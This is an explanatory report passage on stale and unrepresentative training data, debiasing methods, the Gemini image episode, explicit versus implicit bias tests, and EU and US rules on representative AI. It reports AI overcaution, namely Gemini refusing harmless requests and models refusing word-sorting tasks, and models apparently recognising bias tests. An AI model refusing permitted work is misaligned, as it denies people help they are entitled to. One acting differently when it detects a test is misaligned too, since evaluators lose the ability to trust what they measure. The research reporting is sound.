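The most thorough way to update a model is to train a new one. According to *TiC-LM*, developers typically do this on many or all of the past web crawls together. Including so much older text limits the update. Suppose a corpus contains equal amounts of text from each of the past twelve years, so its mean age is six years. A year later, the developer adds the same amount of text from the new year and retrains. The corpus now covers thirteen years and its mean age is 6.5 years, so the average date of the text has moved forward by only six months over that year.

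After ten such updates, the mean age of the training text would be eleven years. If women's share of surgeons kept rising by half a point a year, the shortfall due to age would grow from 3 points to 5.5, even though every model was up to date when it came out. Without retraining, the shortfall would reach 8 points. Developers could slow the ageing by collecting more text from recent years than from early ones, or stop it by discarding old text, but models trained only on new text lose some of what they had learned before.

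### Continued training on recent text

Continuing an existing model's next-word training on recent pages is cheaper than training a new model. When Öncel and colleagues did this with six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the average score on news questions about events after each model's cutoff rose by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. No model's average score on thirteen general tests changed by more than 0.01. A carefully selected 6 billion tokens worked about as well as a broader 40 billion. Performance levelled off within the first third of training, so short, regular updates look affordable.

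These averages don't show the many changes in both directions. On true-or-false questions about events after its cutoff, OLMo 2 7B went from wrong to right on 25.3% and from right to wrong on 13.1%. Some of these changes probably came from guessing, since each question had only two possible answers.

Öncel and colleagues did not measure how the models portrayed social groups. A large change in the models' fiction is unlikely, because the text came from FineWeb-Edu, which favours educational pages over entertainment. A model could learn about a new government from such pages while seeing very few new stories.

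Late training can change a model's habits as well as its facts, though. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* examined OLMo 2, whose pretraining ends with a smaller, curated set of text. During this stage, the year implied by the model's verb tenses moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-parameter version and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-parameter version. The counts of tenses in the training text shifted in the same direction. Verb tense is very different from the gender of a surgeon, but a model fills in both without explicit instruction.

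### Tuning a model to a target year

A corpus that covers many years contains several versions of the same fact, and a model may have learned the latest version but still give an older one. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) measured this and tried to correct it in *Set the Clock*. They had GPT-4 turn year-by-year Wikipedia tables into 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. The questions were meant to leave out the year, as in "Who is the president of the United States?" In a manual check of 200 questions and their answers, 92.5% were correct.

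Zhao and colleagues mainly tested Meta's Llama 2 70B, whose training data ended in September 2022. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlapped with the correct answer. The model's answers matched the facts of 2019 best. It scored only 17.2 against the facts of 2022, but 55.9 when they compared each answer with the year it matched best, so the model often gave answers that had once been right. The higher score is somewhat inflated, because the average question had about 17 different correct answers over the period and a guess could match any of them.

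Zhao and colleagues then tried three ways of making the model's answers more current. The simplest was to add "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five worked examples. In the second, they tuned the model on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers. They picked questions that the model could already sometimes answer correctly, because they wanted to bring out existing knowledge rather than teach new facts. In the third, they trained the model to state the most recent year for which it knew an answer, and then give that answer.

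| Version of Llama 2 70B | Score against 2022 answers | Score against the best-fitting year |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompted with the year and examples | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Tuned on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Tuned to give its latest known answer | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Tuning on 2022 answers improved the score by 62%, and prompting improved it nearly as much. With tuning, however, users don't have to mention the year. Scores also rose for smaller versions of Llama 2, from 10.4 to 17.6 with 7 billion parameters and from 13.0 to 20.5 with 13 billion.

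The tuned model seems to have learned which period to answer from. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions, and those that resembled the training questions improved no more than the rest. Tuning on answers from random years generally did not move the model towards the present. Zhao and colleagues also tuned the model to 2010, which raised its score for that year by a factor of up to 2.8. The model was easiest to tune to 2019, not 2022, probably because people had not yet written much about the most recent events.

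Even the best version still gave mostly wrong or outdated answers for 2022, and the experiment covered only short factual answers in English. Even if similar tuning worked for portrayals of people, its benefit would be limited. A model that wrote about surgeons as three-year-old text does, instead of nine-year-old text, would reduce the part of the gap caused by the text's age from 4.5 points to 1.5, but it would not reduce the part caused by writers leaving women out.

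Later work has looked for methods that require fewer resources. *TARDIS* (2025) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds a calculated adjustment to its internal representation of a text, to compensate for the difference between the text's period and the training period. This improved accuracy by up to 19.2%. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) describes a prompting method that supplies correct facts from neighbouring years, which works only if reliable facts for those years are available.

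Models' habits have proved harder to change than their answers. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* reports that when researchers tuned eight models on examples with shifted years, only one model's verb tenses came to match the target year. A model tuned to give this year's facts may therefore keep the default characters it learned in pretraining.

### Live search

A system with live search adds the pages it finds to the model's prompt. If someone asks what share of surgeons are women, a recent labour survey in the prompt will usually let the model answer correctly. Search results can also supply a group's new name.

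A system has little reason to search when asked for a story about a surgeon, and if it did, it might find other stories with the same skew as the corpus. Even a page stating that 30% of surgeons are women would not determine the gender of one invented surgeon. To match that figure, the model would have to write about a woman in three out of ten stories, across separate conversations. A model that always chose the most likely option could write about a man every time without contradicting the page.

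The evidence on what newer and more representative data can fix is indirect. Kazemi and colleagues found that models that could answer that most cooks are women still made most of the cooks in their scripts men, so having the right fact available is not enough to make the scripts reflect it. Prompting has a similar limit with dates. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* found that instructions specifying a year changed the year models gave when asked in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%.

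Neither experiment tested search, either alone or combined with group shares. Researchers could run a simple, direct test by requesting a thousand stories with search off, a thousand with search on, and a thousand with a labour survey pasted into the prompt, then counting the characters from each social group.

### Reweighting the text

Developers can also change how often they train a model on each passage. To raise women from 15% to 30% of the surgeons in a corpus, they would have to use each passage about a female surgeon roughly 2.4 times as often as they do now. This corrects the share without adding new people, so if the corpus contains 1,500 passages about female surgeons, the model still learns from the same 1,500, including any stereotypes in them. For a very small group, developers might have to repeat a few passages so often that the model memorises and reproduces them.

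Weighting by date achieves less. In a corpus that covers twelve years evenly, giving the newest six years triple weight lowers the mean age of the text from 6 years to 4.5, which makes a difference of 0.75 points for the surgeons.

Finding the right passages is also difficult. A developer who searched for the phrase "female surgeon" could leave the plain word "surgeon" as strongly associated with men as before. Searching for passages that refer to a surgeon as "she" would work better. To give more weight to text written *by* members of a group, the developer would need to know who wrote it, and most web pages don't include that information.

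### What a representative corpus would represent

When the training data contains too little text from a group to reweight, developers can collect more from its members. The clearest benefit is better service for those members as users, since Grieve and colleagues expect a model to process a group's language less accurately when its corpus contains little of that language. New text could also improve how the model portrays the group, because the model could learn from members' own accounts instead of outsiders' descriptions.

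A small group may be unable to produce enough text to be represented proportionally in training data. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. For a people of 5,000 who make up 0.01% of a country's residents, a proportional share would be 1.5 billion tokens. Each member, including children, would have to supply 300,000 tokens, or two to three novels' worth of text.

Before collecting data, developers have to decide what the corpus should represent. Grieve and colleagues recommend defining a target variety of language, dividing it into smaller varieties and sampling from each. They argue that many problems with language models arise because the variety in the corpus doesn't match the one the model is meant to represent. They leave the choice of target open, and there are at least three candidates.

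A corpus could represent all the text that people have written. Even a perfect sample of that text would be dominated by those who write most, and if writers have neglected female surgeons, the corpus would contain little about them. A corpus could instead represent the language of the model's current users or readers. This would help a chatbot understand their requests, but the users may be younger or richer than the country as a whole, and their writing may neglect the same people.

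The corpus could also represent the population by giving every resident's writing equal weight. This would make authorship more equal, but would not guarantee an accurate picture of who does which job. Suppose women write 30% of a corpus, and 35% of the surgeons they write about are women, compared with 15% of the surgeons men write about. If both write about surgeons equally often, 21% of the surgeons in the corpus are women. Giving women half of the text raises this to 25%, which is still below the actual share of surgeons who are women, 30%. A developer who wants the corpus to match the profession has to check who appears in the text as well as who wrote it.

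### Records that nobody has

Some gaps remain because nobody recorded the missing information. Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool learned from the company's past hiring, which had favoured men. Suppose a company with a similar history had 100 male applicants and 50 equally qualified female applicants, and hired 50 of the men and 5 of the women. It would have records of how well those 5 women did the job, but not of how the 45 it rejected would have done.

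More recent files would have the same gap if the company still hired in the same way. Giving the 5 women more weight would not add any information about the other 45. The company could not recover the missing information from its own archive, but it could change its hiring and wait for results, or look for comparable records from other employers.

Complete and accurate data would still reproduce an unequal society. In a perfect corpus, 30% of surgeons would be women, even if unfair barriers were keeping the real figure that low. Perfect data also would not prevent later distortion. If a program sampled the surgeon's gender from these odds at a temperature of 0.5, women's share would fall to 16%, almost as low as in the flawed corpus.

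### Model-written text in the corpus

New text can also include model output, which brings the patterns in that output back into training. Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme version of this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new training set, fine-tuned the next model on that set, and repeated the process. Later models became worse at predicting the real text, and their output lost some of its rarer content. Keeping 10% of the original text in each round greatly reduced the damage. The experiment measured how well the models predicted words, so it doesn't show how fast a social group would disappear from model output.

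The same process could shrink a group's share of model outputs with each new model. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the surgeons in human writing, and sampling at a temperature of 0.7 reduces that share to 12% in a model's stories. If each new model learned only from the previous model's stories, the share would fall to 6% in the next model's stories and 2% in those of the model after that.

The effect is much smaller when people still write most of the text. If models wrote 24% of each new corpus, which is Visokay and colleagues' rough figure for the web, the minority's share of the corpus would settle at a little under 18%, and its share of the stories at about 10%. The effect would grow if models wrote more of the web.

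Developers often use models to write nearly all of their tuning data, so it may be a more immediate problem than web text. Karouzos and colleagues linked the largest loss of variety in OLMo 3 to tuning examples from only two other models. Developers can limit model-written text more easily in tuning data than in web text, because they know where their tuning examples came from.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

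Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires representative data for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, although the requirement doesn't apply yet. In the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* page, the data for training and testing such a system must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for its intended purpose, and as complete and error-free as possible. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people the system will be used on, and take account of the place and setting where it will be used.

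The law thus defines representativeness by the people a system affects, not by all text or a country's whole population. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. These rules would cover a recruitment tool like Amazon's, but a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because it writes stories about surgeons.

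In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The same regulation changed the rules on using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. Such data includes ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not gender. Article 10(5) used to allow only providers of high-risk systems to use it for this purpose. A new Article 4a replaced that paragraph and extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The new article already applies, so that companies can prepare for the later duties.

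A company may use the sensitive data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It must secure the data, keep it from other parties, record why it was needed, and delete it once the bias is corrected. EU data protection bodies had asked for such limits in January 2026, the National Law Review reported. For systems that are not high-risk, the bias must also be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. It is unclear whether leaving a group out of fiction would meet that test. Article 4a permits developers of these systems to correct bias but does not require them to.

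Article 10 doesn't specify how close a dataset must come to a population to count as "sufficiently representative". Technical standards will supply some of the detail. Napolitano (2026) explains in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that a draft standard on testing for bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026, and that its final version will strongly influence what companies have to do in practice.

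## How active debiasing works and where it overshoots

Active debiasing is the deliberate use of training, instructions or filtering to change how a model portrays people, beyond supplying representative data. Developers can use it when better data doesn't produce the portrayals they want. It can be applied to the training text, to the model during tuning, or to a single request. The examples below take the target portrayal as given, since choosing it is a separate decision.

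### Swapping words in the training text

In counterfactual data substitution, a program randomly picks about half of the passages in a body of text and swaps their gendered words, such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother". *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) uses a 2020 version of this technique as a baseline for its own method.

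Suppose women are 15% of the surgeons in a corpus. Swapping the gender in half of the passages gives 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 85% = 50%. The same swap also brings women to 50% of nurses, engineers or any other occupation, whatever their starting share. A developer who wanted 30% would have to swap about 21% of the passages about surgeons, and would need a different rate for every other occupation.

Swapping also introduces errors. "Her" can correspond to "his" or "him", so a swap can pick the wrong word, and a swapped biography of a real president describes a woman who never held office. A passage about a male surgeon, changed to be about a woman, contains nothing about women's experience as surgeons. The method suits gender because English has matching pairs of gendered words, but turning a story about a Muslim family into one about a Hindu family would mean changing the names, festivals and perhaps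 the food.

### Tuning on examples and preferences

Developers can also write example answers that show each group in the proportion they want, then tune the model on them. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, using 750 sentences about 15 occupations. Each sentence combined at least one word for assertiveness with at least one for warmth, so a nurse, for example, would be confident as well as caring. The number of parameters adjusted in training was only 0.08% of the model's total. The paper found that tuning on examples worked and preference learning did not. However, a program had built the sentences from 18 templates, so they were much simpler than a story.

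*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, covering 39 British and American occupations. In the main test, the researchers asked a model to state a worker's gender and collected 100 answers for each occupation. In another, the model wrote a story about a day in the worker's life. The target was either the gender split in official labour statistics or an even split.

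The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with American occupations and an even split as the target. Each figure is the average distance, in percentage points, between women's share of the output and 50%.

| Method | Stated gender | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31 | 38 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 41 | 35 |
| Tuning on examples | 5 | 37 |
| Direct preference optimization | 50 | 36 |
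| Jiang and colleagues' method | 6 | 38 |

Tuning on examples worked well for stated gender. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, failed completely. Its average error was 50 points, which is possible only if the model gives all workers within each occupation the same gender. This happened with all four models.

This collapse is surprising because the preference data were balanced, and half of the preferred answers were men and half were women. The formula that Slocum and colleagues derived for preference tuning predicts that evenly divided preferences leave the odds unchanged. Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the method's tendency to converge on a single best answer.

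### Tuning towards a set distribution

Jiang and colleagues' own method separates the choice of gender from the writing of the answer. It adds a marker for each group, such as 0 for men and 1 for women, which the model has to produce before anything else. Training then adjusts the odds of the markers and teaches the model to write text that fits them. The quantity that training minimises is

L_total = L_KL + L_KTO.

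The first term, L_KL, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the odds of the markers are from the target. If *P\**(*i*) is the target share of group *i* and *P*(*i*) is the probability that the model gives to its marker, then

L_KL = Σ *P\**(*i*) log(*P\**(*i*) / *P*(*i*)).

With a target of 50/50, this penalty is about 0.51 if the model's odds are 90/10, 0.02 if they are 60/40, and zero if they match the target. Unlike a preference between two answers, it penalises the model for overshooting the target as well as for falling short.

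The second term uses Kahneman–Tversky optimization, a form of preference tuning that scores accepted and rejected answers separately. An accepted answer consists of a group's marker and matching text, and groups appear among the accepted answers in the target proportions. Each accepted answer has a rejected counterpart with another group's marker and text. For any answer *y*, let *R*(*y*) be the logarithm of its probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the original. Let *z*₀ be the average drift between the two models. In the settings that Jiang and colleagues used,

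L_KTO = average of [1 − σ(β(*R*(accepted) − *z*₀))] + [1 − σ(β(*z*₀ − *R*(rejected)))],

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls when accepted answers become more likely relative to the average drift and rejected ones become less likely. Because σ flattens out, an answer that is already far on the right side adds little further pressure.

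When someone uses the tuned model, the program draws a marker at random according to the learned probabilities, and the model continues from that marker. If the marker for women has a probability of 30%, about three in ten answers should be about women, even across separate conversations.

For stated gender, the method was almost as accurate as the test could measure. In samples of 100, a model with even odds would miss 50% by about 4 points on average by chance. With the method, Qwen2.5-7B missed by 5 points for British occupations and 6 for American ones. Without L_KL, its error for British occupations rose to 50 points. The method also did better than tuning on examples when the target was the actual workforce. Women are 21% of American software developers, but they made up 8% in the untuned model's outputs and only 2% after tuning on examples.

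This success did not extend to gender in stories. The error for American occupations was 38 points both before and after debiasing, equivalent to an 88/12 split where the target was 50/50. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's associations between gender and occupation are harder to override in longer text. The method did make the emotional tone of stories more balanced, so it could influence some aspects of long texts. The failure on gender matters more than the good results on short answers because the main concern here is how stories portray people.

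Shrestha and Srinivasan also tuned models on short template sentences about professions, using a Kullback–Leibler loss. This reduced the mismatch with US labour statistics by 50–62% for two Llama 3 models. Before tuning, these models showed a notable bias relative to the statistics, though none relative to an even split.

### Instructions and self-critique

Adding an instruction to the prompt is easier than changing the model. But stating the target percentages made Qwen2.5-7B's answers less accurate, and telling it to follow real-world statistics raised the error in its stories from 26 points to between 43 and 44. The model would also still have to choose at random with the right odds in each separate conversation, as it would with a statistic found by live search.

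*Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models*, by Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues at Google (2023), proposed a more elaborate method called collective-critique and self-voting. The model drafts an answer and generates several critiques of the draft's lack of diversity. It then uses the critiques to write revised drafts and votes on which is the most diverse. The method requires no handwritten example answers or retraining. In the paper's tests with Flan-PaLM 540B, then a large Google model, this method improved diversity substantially, while earlier prompting methods produced no notable improvement.

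Self-critique works best on answers that include several people, such as a list of scientists, because a single list can be diverse in a way that a story about one surgeon can't. If 80% of the surgeons in the first drafts are men and the critique step changes half of those men to women, the share of women rises from 20% to 60%. If it changes all of them, every surgeon is a woman, even though each change may improve the draft by the critique's own standard.

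*Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method. It rewrites the request with cues from several cultures and languages, generates an answer to each version and combines the answers. This method has the same limitation when the user wants a single character. A simpler solution would be for ordinary software to draw the character's group at random and add it to the request, though the software would need to detect which requests leave that choice open.

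### More women in the same order

Many current models write about a far higher share of women than the workforce contains, perhaps partly because developers wanted to correct an earlier shortage. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* examined ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model wrote 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations, and the researchers inferred the main character's gender from the name. Averaged over occupations, men's share was 14 to 29 percentage points lower than in US labour statistics, depending on the model. In the median occupation, men were less than 20% of the main characters in every model.

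The order of the occupations was still stereotypical. The study measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two lists put every pair of occupations in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in reverse. Agreement with people's ratings of how male or female each job seemed ranged from 0.46 to 0.74. A tau of 0.74 means that about 87% of pairs were in the same order. Agreement with labour statistics was lower for all ten models, at 0.34 to 0.66. This may be partly because the statistics combine some jobs that people rated separately, such as writer and author.

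A model can produce a surplus of women and still rank occupations stereotypically by their share of women. This could happen if tuning multiplied the odds that a character is a woman by six in every occupation.

| Occupation | Women before | Odds before | Odds after | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 15% | 0.18 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Surgeon | 30% | 0.43 | 2.57 | 72% |
| Teacher | 75% | 3.00 | 18.0 | 95% |
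| Nurse | 88% | 7.33 | 44.0 | 98% |

Women's average share rises from 52% to 79%, but the order of the occupations is unchanged, and the odds that a nurse is a woman are still about 42 times the odds for an engineer. If the target was an even split, the shift corrected the share for engineers but made the share for nurses worse. If the target was to match the workforce, and the starting shares were correct, the shift made the shares for all four occupations worse. A general push towards women can't produce an even split, because that would require multiplying the odds for engineers by 5.7 and dividing those for nurses by 7.3.

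The study attributes the surplus partly to tuning because GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model without this kind of tuning, made 82% of its characters men. That is weak evidence, since GPT-2 XL was also trained on a different corpus and was much smaller than today's models. The stage-by-stage results for OLMo 3 are better evidence, though they don't show that its developers intended the increase. The effect also appears outside stories. *Hire Me or Not?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on decisions about people and occupations and found that GPT-4o-mini favoured women.

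### Google's Gemini image generator

The best-known case of overshooting is Google's Gemini chatbot, which Google stopped from generating pictures of people in February 2024, about three weeks after launching the feature. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics, including Elon Musk, had accused the company of being "woke" after the tool misrepresented the race of historical figures. According to the technology site MobileSyrup, the tool had produced racially diverse groups when users requested Nazi-era German soldiers, and had added non-white people to pictures of the US Founding Fathers.

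Google published its own explanation the next day, titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan (2024) wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who requests a picture of football players or a person walking a dog may well want to see more than one ethnicity. But a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce what the user described.

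Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, he wrote, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. He also wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group.

The first fault came from applying a correction meant for open prompts to prompts that already determined who should appear. A picture of football players has no single correct ethnic mix, but the Founding Fathers were real people, all of them white. No target percentage would have worked for both requests, so the system had to recognise the difference between them. Users had not requested the adjustment, so someone who knew little about the period could have thought the result was historically accurate.

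Raghavan called the adjustment "tuning" without describing it further. It may have been additional training, instructions added to users' requests, or both. Either could cause the same error in a language model's stories, such as a British cabinet of 1900 with several female ministers.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) have since tested whether models recognise when groups should be treated differently. For *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, they wrote 16,000 questions covering eight scenarios. One example is the US military draft, which applies to men but not to women, so an answer that treats both alike is wrong. In tests of ten models, they found that existing ways of reducing bias could backfire on such questions.

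Models may overshoot partly because they have to identify a relevant difference and make a decision in one step. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that this leads them to fall back on equal treatment. The ten models tested did significantly better when they first looked for relevant differences and then decided. A story generator could similarly check first whether the request or its setting determines who the characters are, and choose their identities at random only if neither does, but this use still needs testing.

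### Fair answers and biased associations

Tuning can also teach a model to give fair answers to obvious questions about groups while stereotypes persist in its other output. Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people express when asked for their views, from implicit bias, which indirect tests reveal. For language models, the terms describe two kinds of test.

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 standard tests of explicit bias. On ambiguous questions about people from different groups, it correctly answered 98% of the time that there was not enough information. They then had eight models write one of two names or group labels next to each word in a list. The models showed stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one example, GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight pleasant words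 and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones.

The models also made biased choices in everyday situations. When asked to assign two workshops to a married couple, Julia and Ben, GPT-4 was more likely to suggest that Julia lead the one on weddings and Ben the one on management. These biases were weaker than those in the word-association test. Both tests force a choice, which can exaggerate a slight preference, much as always picking the most likely word does.

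In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama 3 70B linked "black" with negative words, guilt and weapons, both before and after tuning. With tuning, biased answers fell from 49.6% to 8.1% in explicit tests but rose from 64.1% to 91.4% in word-association tests, where 50% would be unbiased.

Much of that increase may reflect associations with colours rather than race. When the prompt stated that the words referred to colours, the tuned model's result was almost the same, at 93.6%. When the researchers replaced the words with racially distinctive names such as DeShawn and Jake, it fell to 38.5%, a bias in the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues argue that the tuned model no longer treats "black" and "white" as racial terms in ambiguous prompts, so its safety training has no effect on them. In a smaller Llama model, they replaced the internal representation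 of the two words with one taken from a prompt about race. This reduced the biased associations from 97.3% to 71.2%, which supports their explanation but leaves much of the bias unexplained.

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found no such increase in two small Llama 3.2 models during tuning. As training continued, explicit bias fell, almost to zero in the larger model, while implicit bias stayed roughly stable. The two studies agree that a large improvement on explicit tests doesn't imply one on indirect tests.

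Letting a model reason before it answers sometimes reduces implicit social bias. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word-association test for 15 stereotypes. A score of 1 means fully stereotyped answers and 0 means no bias.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
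| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT figures compare two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Reasoning did not similarly reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative connotations of the word "cause". The models may therefore have identified the test as one about stereotypes, in which case the improvement might not extend to stories that don't resemble a test.

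*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, provides direct evidence that a model can recognise such tests. Lee and Lai measured how much reasoning five models wrote before sorting names into categories. The instructions either followed a stereotype, by placing men with careers and women with family, or reversed it. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the instructions went against the usual associations. Three other models showed a similar pattern, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually wrote more when the instructions followed a stereotype about race or gender. Claude's reasoning mentioned the Implicit Association Test, the psychological test behind the experiment, 1,672 times.

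Using more reasoning tokens does not make an answer biased, since the instructions specified how to sort the names. All five models also used more tokens when told to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the measure reflects unfamiliar pairings in general, not only prejudice. The refusals are more worrying. Nearly all of them came in the tests about race, and 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the instructions reversed the usual association, pairing African Americans with pleasant words and European Americans with unpleasant ones. For Claude, 84% came when the instructions followed the stereotype, so safety training can lead two models to refuse opposite requests.

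The divide between explicit and indirect tests is less clear in some newer models. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and concluded that models counter stereotypes in explicit tests but reproduce them in implicit ones. Their figures only partly support this. When asked outright which of two people should receive authority or resources, the models refused 16% of the time, but 98% of the answers they did give were stereotypical, compared with 82% when they completed sentences. The models also refused to link racial groups with negative descriptions in 13.6% of cases, but with positive ones in only 3.4%. Blocking negative descriptions therefore does little to stop a model from reserving positive ones for one group.

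### Testing a correction

A developer can't judge a correction by the measure it was designed to improve. Tuning on examples nearly eliminated the error in stated gender but left the stories almost unchanged. A sound evaluation would compare the model before and after the correction on several kinds of request.

| Request | Result to look for |
|---|---|
| Many separate stories about surgeons, engineers and nurses | The target share in each occupation, not only on average |
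| The same for occupations and languages absent from the tuning | The target share there too |
| A scene with the US Founding Fathers | The historical people, unchanged |
| A story about a teacher from a named group | That group, with no more refusals than for any other |
| A question about who is subject to the US draft | The legal difference between men and women |
| A choice between two people known only by name | No preference linked to gender or ethnicity |
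| Mathematics and general instructions | No loss of ability |

Jiang and colleagues ran some of these checks. They tuned models on British occupations and tested them on American ones, many of which were new to the models. With an even target, Qwen2.5-7B's error was still only 5 points, but Llama 3.1 8B's was 13, which was worse than after ordinary tuning on examples. Tuning Qwen2.5-7B towards the actual British workforce barely changed its mathematics score, from 81.4% to 81.1%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 67.6% to 65.2%.

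Developers should run the indirect tests with reasoning both on and off, since that setting alone reduced Claude's measured bias by about 70%. They should also vary the wording, because a model may behave well only when a prompt resembles a familiar test. For stories, they should check what the characters do as well as how many belong to each group, because a model could make half of its surgeons women and still have a man perform every difficult operation.

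Counting each trait separately can hide a missing group. Suppose the surgeons in a hundred generated stories include 50 women and 12 Black people, but all 12 are men. The correction would meet both of the developer's targets without producing a single Black woman. If gender and race were independent, about six of the hundred surgeons should be Black women, and the chance of getting none would be only about 0.2%.

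## When active debiasing is warranted

Suppose women are 15% of the surgeons in a model's stories, 30% of the country's surgeons and half of its population. A developer who can correct this still has to decide how far to go. Raising the share to 30% would make the stories more accurate about the profession, and few people would object. People disagree about whether to go further. On the fidelity view, a model should portray the world as official figures measure it, so the developer should stop at 30%, and a model with accurate, current data needs no further correction. On the justice view, the 30% is partly the result of unfair barriers, and a developer who copies that figure has chosen to repeat their effects.

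### Portraying the world as it is

People use models to learn about the world, and a false picture misleads them even if it is well intended. Matching published figures also limits developers' discretion. Anyone can check whether a company has matched the official share of women among surgeons, but a company that portrays a fairer society has to decide what that society looks like on behalf of millions of users who had no say. Portraying society as fairer than it is can also hide the injustice that prompted the change.

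The US government adopted a version of the fidelity view in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty. Its "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them. The order's main example of an ideology is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it defines to include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". It cites a model, apparently Google's Gemini, that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures.

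The order doesn't fully settle how a model should portray invented people. A request for a story about a surgeon isn't a request for facts, so the truth-seeking principle doesn't determine the surgeon's gender. The neutrality principle covers only intentional judgments. Ordinary preference tuning could make 94% of a model's surgeons women without the developer intending it. On a literal reading, a developer who then deliberately lowered the share to 30% would be manipulating representation.

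The order also doesn't specify a baseline for measuring manipulation. The untuned model can't serve as one, because old text and missing writers have already distorted its output. Sampling can skew the stories even when the corpus is perfect, so making them match the profession takes more than good data and may require active debiasing.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. The memorandum repeats both principles but omits the words "such as DEI". New contracts for language models must include terms on the principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and performs, user guides and a way to report outputs that violate the principles.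 These minimum requirements do not include counting the people in a model's outputs. Agencies may also request bias test results or a list of changes made to satisfy any regulator outside the US federal government. Hickok (2026) objected that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny.

The memorandum stays in force until December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise, but agencies have begun to apply it in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has softened the wording in its new contract clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual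 questions accurately. The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend use of the model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

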